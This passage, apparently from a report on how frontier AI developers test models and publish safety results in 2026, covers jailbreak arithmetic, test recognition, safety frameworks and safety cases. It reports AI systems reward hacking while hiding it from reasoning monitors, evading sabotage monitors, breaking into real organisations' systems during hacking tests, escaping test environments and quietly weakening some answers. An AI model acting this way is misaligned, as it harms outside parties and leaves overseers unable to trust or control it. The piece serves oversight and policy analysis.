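A similar formula applies to attackers, and it underlies the earlier example of a filter that stops 99% of harmful requests. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of *k* independent attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.001, that chance is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. One person running a script for an afternoon would therefore probably get past a safeguard that stops 999 attacks in 1,000.

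Together, the two results show that a red-teaming exercise in which every attack fails is only limited evidence that a model is secure. After 300 failed attacks, the tester still can't rule out a success rate of 1% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made 300 more attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The same arithmetic shows why a published rate needs a clear denominator. If the 0.41% for prompt injections is the chance that a single attempt works, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the figure already accounts for repeated attempts and the defence is very strong.

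Real attackers' attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from each refusal, so *p* rises as they go, and once someone posts a working jailbreak, thousands of others can succeed on their first attempt. The formula can also overestimate the risk, because someone who repeats the same bad idea 1,000 times may fail every time, and a developer that suspends suspicious accounts can cut *k* to a handful. The formula is useful for showing how fast small chances add up, but it doesn't forecast what a particular attacker will achieve. For that, a tester would want skilled people to attack the model over weeks and record how long each success took.

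### Worn-out tests and models that recognise them

More trials don't help if the test has stopped measuring what it was built for. Saturation is the simplest case. Once a model gets nearly everything right, the score can't show how much further its ability goes, and the next model will get the same score. Anthropic ran into this with a test in which an AI agent conducts an influence campaign. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are fair, but the test was supposed to settle whether the model had reached a worrying level, and it stopped being informative at about that level.

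Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data, so the model may score well from memory. Anthropic (2025) listed contaminated evaluation data among the issues that could affect its risk assessment. A model that can search the web may find the answers online, and the company's September card includes a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. In a test of dangerous capability, contamination makes the model look more capable than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution. Contamination is worse in a behaviour test, because a model that has read about the test may have learned which response the testers hope to see.

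A score can also mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes this possibility in its chemical and biological risk assessment. More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they become harder to build as models improve.

A model may also mistake a real situation for a test and do harm that it would otherwise have avoided. It is therefore risky to take comfort in the idea that a model misbehaves only when it thinks the situation isn't real.

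### When written reasoning stops being informative

Most frontier models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Testers read these steps for evidence that a score alone can't provide, such as whether a model solved a problem or cheated, and whether it suspected it was being tested. This method works only as long as the steps reflect what drives the model's behaviour.

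In October 2026, Google published an unusually clear example of how training can spoil a model's written reasoning as evidence. In a small run, separate from any production model, the training process accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) to the model's written reasoning. According to figures from Google's report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Vocabulary related to hacking fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%.

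If those features track the number of shortcuts, the total rose from 100 at the start to 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to about 80. A tester who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a great improvement, even though the model was cheating more.

Google also looked at a comparable run after it had removed the reasoning from view. The model kept mentioning its shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the change. One small run is good evidence that the effect exists, but it can't establish how large the effect would be in a frontier model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses this evidence to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

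Reasoning can become less useful without any such accident. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report changes of this kind. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and took that as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is even better at this, and that nobody knew so at its release because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet.

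In one sabotage test from the June card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught every attempt, but it missed 9.2% when the model stopped narrating, according to Digital Applied. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research that also suggests monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Testers should therefore look at what a model did, in files, network traffic and finished code, before they read its explanation.

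### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

To measure the full extent of a model's hacking ability, testers have to give it tools, many hours and no safeguards, which also makes the test one of the riskiest things a developer does with the model. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic analysed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. The same outside partner had built all four exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so they did not need to break out of the test environment. None of the instructions specified which systems were in scope.

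In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site where programmers get most of their Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it identified them as real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the episode, it usually carried on, so the stop may have been luck. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

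Anthropic first disclosed three of these cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It described them as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had revised this view. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model carried on much as before until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system when shown individual results from the incident without the earlier context. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

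Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never run an exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. When it built one afterwards, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The drop is encouraging, but the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true in the replication. Anthropic is cautious about applying the lower rate to the real world, and it is hard to see how a simulation could show whether it holds there.

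Proper isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but it can't be the only control. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that on 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet, in a test where the institute had deliberately given the model access. Testers need to check the network connection themselves instead of relying on a sentence in the prompt. They also need to define the permitted targets, give the model a way to stop, and watch the run as it happens.

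Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as simulated. Live monitors also suit capability tests better than the usual safeguards do, because they can let the model attack the practice target at full strength and intervene only when the model goes beyond that target.

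Anthropic has since set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Its first scan of its own records, covering about 141,000 transcripts, found the three cases disclosed in July but missed one from January in which Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic found that case in August, about seven months after it happened. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others of similar severity.

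## How test results become a judgement about risk

After a developer has measured how well a model hacks, or how much it helps a novice plan an attack, somebody has to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Many developers have written rules for making this judgement in a safety framework. Some also support it with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

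### From a score to a decision

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. The developer describes a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with little training make a known biological weapon, and chooses tests to show whether a model has crossed it. If the model has, the developer adds safeguards. Someone then decides whether the remaining risk, called residual risk, is low enough to go ahead.

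Developers cannot test that threshold directly, because they would have to ask novices to make a weapon. They use substitutes such as written questions, planning exercises and harmless laboratory tasks, and experts estimate what the results imply. They also test only at intervals, so they need a warning before a model reaches the threshold. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company sets "alert thresholds" to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. After an alert, Google works out how close the model is to that level and plans a response, which can mean new safeguards or, if the model still seems far from it, a new alert threshold. Anthropic started in 2023 with a fixed sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger level. It dropped the number a year later because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling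 Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations could not yet show how large a buffer should be.

In biology, test results often don't establish whether the risk is low or high. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

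When a result is unclear, the decision depends on how the developer treats the doubt. Anthropic has applied the stricter safeguards in such cases. OpenAI reasoned similarly about hacking in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after internal tests and expert assessments of its unreleased Astra model, the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities". Choosing stricter safeguards when in doubt is sensible, because unnecessary safeguards cost money and annoy users, whereas missing ones could lead to deaths. But as Anthropic also noticed, "we can't rule it out" is a weak argument for persuading governments and other companies to act.

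### Three frameworks on biological weapons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a threshold for helping people of limited skill or means to make biological weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the framework remained the foundation of its approach. Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. The OpenAI wording below is for the company's "High" threshold, which the blog AI Lab Watch quotes in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

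| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People "with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| What crosses the threshold | The model can "significantly help" them make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Help that adds expected harm "at severe scale" in Google's reference scenarios |
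| Compared with what | Not stated for known weapons | The tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Safeguards | Filters, access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties and security controls | Safeguards described in a dedicated report | Safeguards chosen for the model, a safety case, and a recommended level of security |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal group | "The appropriate governance function" |

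The same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. Suppose a model helps science graduates produce a known agent but doesn't help them spread it. It would probably cross OpenAI's threshold, which covers creating the threat, but perhaps not Anthropic's, which also covers deploying it.

OpenAI compares each new model with a fixed baseline of 2021. If it used its rivals' current models instead, every new model would seem to add only a little risk, and perhaps none would ever cross the threshold. Google also uses a fixed baseline for its threshold, but when it judges residual risk, it may consider that another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected. OpenAI has a similar option, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports. This reasoning works for a single release, because one more well-guarded model adds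 little danger when an unguarded one is already available. But if every developer relies on it, the safeguards of the least careful developer become the standard for all of them.

None of the three companies' frameworks gives a test score at which a model crosses the threshold, or a probability of disaster that the company would accept. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". In the same post, AI Lab Watch objected that OpenAI's plans for preventing misuse left it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Outsiders therefore have no numerical limit, like the hospital's 10%, to hold these developers to.

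Insiders make the final decision at all three companies. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how its internal advisory group reviews reports on capabilities and safeguards, assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation to leadership. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report before sending it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

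Anthropic has a further threshold for novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use the model in place of a specialist whom they would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of a few hundred. Anthropic would then extend its existing protections to more kinds of request. It recommends that the whole industry also protect such models against well-resourced attackers, but does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

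Anthropic has tried to show that its existing filters are hard to get past. It built an automated system that attacks its biological weapons classifiers, and compared the results with those of outsiders who were offered rewards for finding jailbreaks between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system to match or beat all the outsiders combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this goal as completed in October, almost three months early. The comparison is useful evidence, although Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

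### What a safety case contains

Google has to prepare a safety case before it fully releases a model that has reached one of the company's critical levels. Anthropic recommends that every developer make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold, which is close to a safety case. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers later used them for oil platforms, railways and military aircraft.

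A safety case has three parts. The claim is what the developer wants to establish, for instance that a reactor will shut down safely if it loses power. The evidence may include test results, calculations and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, usually by dividing the claim into smaller ones that someone can check. Engineers often draw the case as a diagram, and they update the case from the start of design until the system goes out of use.

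This practice suits frontier models less well. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, which modern AI systems lack. A developer would have to revise its safety case much more often than a nuclear operator does.

*Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors, groups the possible arguments for an AI system's safety by what they rely on. The simplest is that the model is unable to cause a given harm, which a developer can support with capability tests. This argument fails once a model becomes capable enough to cause the harm. The developer can then use red-teaming to argue that its safeguards would contain the harm. It can also use evidence about the model's behaviour to argue that the model could do harm but can be trusted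 not to. This is the hardest argument to support, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. For much more powerful systems, the paper adds a fourth argument, which relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible.

Researchers have since worked out some of these arguments in detail. In November 2024, a group that included staff of the UK's AI Security Institute published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. In May 2025, members of the institute sketched a case for trusting an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The developer would train the system through debates between AI systems, and would have to show that doing well in the debates makes the system honest and that the system stays honest in use. Both papers outline how to make an argument, but they don't show that any particular model is safe.

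Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies a similar structure to real models. It divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims that combine all these forms. The first is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities. Others are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. Anthropic supports some of the claims with more specific ones. For example, it considers severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment very unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because of its alignment tests.

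### A small safety case for biological weapons

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model gives a novice no material help towards a biological weapon. It first has to define its terms. Here, a novice is someone with a science degree and no experience of dangerous organisms. Help is material if it raises the share of novices who complete a set of harmless stand-in laboratory tasks by at least 10 percentage points, compared with using the internet alone. The claim then depends on three premises.

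| Premise | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The stand-in tasks cover the steps where novices get stuck | Reviews by biologists and security specialists | A route to a weapon that the reviewers did not consider |
| The model raises novices' success on these tasks by less than 10 points | A controlled trial of the model without its safeguards | Better elicitation, longer practice, or signs that the model did badly on purpose |
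| The result also applies to the model that people will use | A record of versions and a rule for repeating the trial | Further training or new tools that make the model more helpful |

The developer tests the second premise with 400 novices, half of whom may use the model. Suppose 10 of the 200 without the model succeed (5%), and 14 of the 200 with it (7%). The difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 7. Since the whole interval lies below 10 points, the trial supports the premise.

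With only 40 people in each group, and 2 successes against 3, the interval would run from about −8 to 13 percentage points, so the smaller trial could not rule out material help. The difference is not statistically significant in either trial, so a developer that reports only "no significant difference" has not established the premise. It has to show that the data exclude an effect of the size it fixed beforehand.

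This argument may no longer work for the strongest models, such as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic already assumes could help such a novice. The developer then has to claim instead that a novice can't get the help. This claim depends on filters stopping the dangerous requests, monitoring catching people who get round the filters, and nobody stealing the weights. The trial doesn't support it, and red-teaming and security inspections matter much more. Evidence that the model has no harmful aims of its own barely supports it, because the danger comes from the user.

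### How doubt accumulates

If the developer is 95% confident in each of the three premises, it can't be 95% confident that all three are true unless its doubts overlap completely. Each premise has a 5% chance of being false, and the chance that at least one is false can be as high as the sum of those chances:

P(all three true) ≥ 1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.85

If the developer is 95% confident in each of three premises, its confidence that all three are true can be as low as 85%. If the doubts are independent, the figure is 0.95³, or about 86%. It reaches 95% only if the premises are always false together. With ten premises at 95% each, the minimum falls to 50%, and the developer would need 99.5% confidence in each to guarantee 95% for all ten.

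The other 15% is doubt that this argument does not reduce. It is not the probability of an attack, because the model may give no material help even if one of the premises is false, and most people who could get help will never try to make a weapon.

A second line of defence can reduce the doubt. Suppose the developer is 95% confident that the model can't help and 95% confident that its filters would block the help anyway. Only one of these claims has to be true. If the doubts are independent, the chance that both claims are false is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But the same mistake may make both false. If the specialists forgot a type of request, it may be missing from both the trial and the filters' training data. Without evidence that the doubts are independent, the developer can't justify more than 95% confidence that at least one claim is true.

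### Objections to safety cases

These calculations are only as reliable as the 95% figures, which in practice would be somebody's judgement. Critics call this false precision. Anthropic mostly avoids it by using phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", but then readers can't work out how much doubt the whole argument leaves. A better use of the numbers is to find the premise the conclusion depends on most and collect more evidence about it. Rough figures are enough for this.

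Confirmation bias is a more serious problem, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find that it is. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, but in September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed key dangers.

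One remedy is to make authors list defeaters, the findings that would undermine each premise, as in the last column of the table. Another is to give the case to someone who has a reason to attack it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, used non-public data to check part of the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the company's misalignment argument. That review may catch mistakes, but it is weak evidence on whether models like Claude are deceptive.

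Reviewers find it harder to notice a hazard that nobody has listed. The hacking incidents described earlier exposed one such gap in Anthropic's tests. The August report includes a separate claim that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. Stating this claim openly is good practice because the rest of the argument depends on it, but evidence for it is also the hardest to find.

Developers can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research concerns AI doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In July 2026 the company specified that a model would not cross it by merely making up for a slowdown from other causes. This was fair, because the threshold was meant to detect progress that speeds itself up, but it made the threshold harder to reach. On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from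 Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this judgement on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A system card from the day before had stated, with some uncertainty, that the newest model had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, but few readers of the system card would have guessed that the company as a whole was about to declare the threshold met.

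A public record of changes makes this easier to detect. Anthropic publishes one that includes its reasons, and its board must approve changes to the policy. Google also publishes the versions of its framework, although *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the latest was the first to appear without a press release.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. It had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they fell short. The new version has no such general commitment. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some of the stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry.

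Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, no competitor is close behind, and it can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. In the remaining case, a close race in which some competitors are careless, it does not promise to delay.

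Anthropic's reasons were that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the US government had shown little interest in safety rules, and a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. It also argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

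In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argued that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They reasoned that breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny, whereas a report that admits a high risk and justifies deployment anyway will not provoke the same reaction. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own frameworks without adding Anthropic's new reports and public safety goals.

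Anthropic's old commitment was weaker than many people believed. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and in the second version it extended the exception to cases where competitors were about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to think the promise was binding. Williams and Freund blame Anthropic for not correcting that impression, but they came to see the update more favourably because they preferred openness about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. They would have liked more commitments that Anthropic could keep on its own, such as requiring board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

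The disagreement is largely about what would happen if one leading developer paused. If the others carried on, the pause would achieve little and might remove a careful competitor from the field. But a pause would also be a credible warning because of what the developer would give up, and it could move governments and rivals to act. Nobody has tested either prediction, because no developer has made such a pause.

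The November announcement about automated research shows one practical effect of the change. Under the old policy, reaching a lower threshold for automated research would have required Anthropic to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Since February, writing such a case has been only a recommendation for the industry, although Anthropic may include much of the same analysis in its Risk Reports.

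Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. In November it used that freedom to delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Chief executive Dario Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race and said no security incident had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejected a general halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and partly because he believed developers could build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei asserted the optimistic outcome without arguing for it.

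The delay shows that Anthropic can slow down without a binding commitment to do so. Its shares even rose about 7% when the market opened, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But a voluntary delay gives outsiders less to rely on than a commitment would. Anthropic will judge for itself whether it has made enough progress by January, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied.

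## How developers report safety to the public and to regulators

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google assess their test results in private, so outsiders depend on what the companies report. Even if a developer tests carefully and judges the results soundly, it can mislead readers by reporting too late or omitting the test conditions.

### Documents and their readers

Most people start with the system card. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers subjects from weapons to office work. Risk reports are broader and less frequent. Anthropic's August report covers all its models as of 15 July and includes notes on unreleased ones, which have no system card. The September card mainly explains what the new model changes in the August assessment, so someone who reads only the card misses most of the argument behind it.

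Regulators receive some material that the public doesn't, partly because laws now require it. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its duties under Californian and EU rules. A confidential report can include details that would be dangerous to publish, but outsiders can't tell whether the officials who received it had the time or skill to use it. Incident reports can go to the public, regulators or the victim. They are much less useful if they arrive late.

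System cards go out of date quickly. Two days after releasing Fable 5 in June, Anthropic corrected the wrong model name on some charts and a mistake about the effort setting behind one result. It also revised its account of a safeguard. The original card had disclosed that Fable 5 would, without telling users, give deliberately weaker answers to some prompts about building highly capable AI, as the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* reported. Anthropic later modified this limit. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. By then, a customer who relied on the June card would have misunderstood what the product refused.

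### One risk in one system card

In the September card, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop a novel biological weapon. Readers can learn something about this risk from the card, but they have to trust Anthropic for part of the assessment.

Some of the evidence comes from experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated how much it had contributed, from 0 to 4. A 3 meant help comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant rare insights at the level of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but another gave it 0, meaning it was no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

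Other results look more worrying. In a defensive exercise, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. On a test of RNA sequence design, Mythos 5.1 matched the best of the American specialists who took it.

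Anthropic gave more weight to the weaknesses that its red-teamers described. The model rarely had new ideas, misrepresented some published findings, and gave doses and yields that turned out to be guesses. These are good reasons to doubt that it could replace a leading specialist. But readers can't see the transcripts or the plans, so they can't tell whether the chemist who gave a 0 found a real weakness or used the model badly.

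The choice of model version raises another doubt. Anthropic first states that it ran all the evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that several scores came from an earlier version without safeguards, which most of the red-teamers also used. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version. If so, the testing understated what the released model can do, which is a more dangerous error than overstating it. Anthropic discloses this, says it saw similar weaknesses in the final model, and lowers its confidence modestly.

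Like Anthropic's framework, the card gives no score that would have changed the verdict. Anthropic sets "notable" scores for its automated tests, and Mythos 5.1 exceeded several of them, but Anthropic treats such scores as necessary but not sufficient evidence. The gap remained in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the next model had not crossed the threshold, but asked what higher number would have triggered it. In the exercise for that model, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without AI would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Without a stated trigger, readers can't tell how close these rising numbers are to the threshold.

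### What makes a test result usable

Reports on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models include the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about virology. SecureBio, an outside evaluator that helped create the test, wrote the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The table compares that report's summary with Anthropic's card.

| What a reader needs | Mythos 5.1, tested by Anthropic | GPT-6.2 Astra, tested by SecureBio |
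|---|---|---|
| Score | 58% | About 61% |
| Model version | Several of the biology scores come from an earlier version | The first of several pre-release versions |
| Elicitation | Test software updated to support different levels of reasoning effort | SecureBio chose the methods, with suggestions from OpenAI |
| Trials | The average of repeated trials | At least 10 runs of the full test |
| Uncertainty | A 95% confidence interval, on a chart | A range of about 59% to 62% across four versions |
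| Human baseline | Experts scored 22.1% | Experts scored 21.6% |
| Safeguards | Off for several of the biology scores | Biology classifiers off, and refused questions left out of the score |

A three-point gap between companies with different test software is very weak evidence that OpenAI's model knows more virology. When Anthropic updated its test software, Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order although neither model had changed. The gap of more than 35 points between either model and the human experts is far too large for differences in test software to explain.

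Results on refusals depend even more on the version. SecureBio also tested whether Astra would help someone evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With the biology classifiers off, the first version refused 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them, as did every version with the full production safeguards. A reported refusal rate is of little use unless it comes with the version tested and the safeguards that were on.

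Even honest testers can publish different scores for the same product. In Anthropic's coding tool, testers of Fable 5 had to check a separate log to see which answers came from its fallback model, Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how some testers tried to score Fable 5 alone, while others scored what a customer would get, including refusals and Opus 4.8's answers. Both approaches are reasonable as long as testers say which one they used.

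Researchers have turned such requirements into checklists. The best developed is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* because developers often published too little for outsiders to judge the quality of a test. It has 28 criteria in six categories for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, with examples of good reporting. A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the criteria. Those reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison shows ordinary practice rather than broken promises. The first version of STREAM covers only one kind of test, so a developer could meet every criterion and still describe its hacking tests or human trials badly.

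Counts of disclosed incidents depend partly on how much each developer publishes. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* used an AI agent to search public documents for cases of misbehaviour that developers had described in enough detail to study. Of the 24 cases it found, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic had published more, and its models probably did not cause seven-eighths of the industry's incidents. Ranking developers by these counts would penalise Anthropic for publishing more.

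### What developers withhold

Secrecy can improve a test by ensuring that the model hasn't memorised the answers. For an exploratory biology test in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public, and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. Turner (2026) quotes the details in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. The secrecy also means that outsiders can't check OpenAI's marking.

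Developers also have good reason to withhold hazardous details. A transcript of a red-teaming session might contain much of a weapons plan, and an attacker could use a precise list of the model's mistakes to see which steps to check elsewhere. Defensive exercises avoid part of this problem. For example, Anthropic could name the fungus in its crop exercise and describe a trade-off between resistance genes that the specialists noticed and the model did not flag.

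Redactions made to protect trade secrets are harder to assess, because a developer may also want to hide the same figure to avoid embarrassment. In September, Anthropic concluded from internal measures that AI had not doubled the pace of its research. It had removed many of those measures from the public version of the August risk report as too sensitive, so readers cannot tell how close the figures came to the limit.

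Developers have found some compromises between publishing everything and withholding it. In a redacted report, they can mark each gap and give the reason for it. Anthropic's August report has a section on the scope of its redactions, so readers know that something is missing. A summary is easier to read, but omissions are harder to spot unless the full document is also available, as it is for SecureBio's assessment. A developer can also show everything to a few outsiders and let them publish their opinion, as Anthropic did when METR reviewed part of its August report. Readers then have to trust METR as well as Anthropic, but this is better than relying on Anthropic alone if METR is free to disagree in public.

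None of these reasons justifies leaving out most of the details in the table above. The number of trials wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, and knowing whether the safeguards were on would be of little help to a competitor. When a developer omits such details, the reason is more likely to be carelessness than concern about security.

### How incidents became public in 2026

Some of the year's incidents became public because a developer chose to report them. In July, OpenAI disclosed, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that an internal model built to work alone for long periods had behaved in unwanted ways that the company's "existing deployment evaluations had not captured". This was useful to anyone relying on the same tests. OpenAI also disclosed that month that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports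 on the attack in August, though Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

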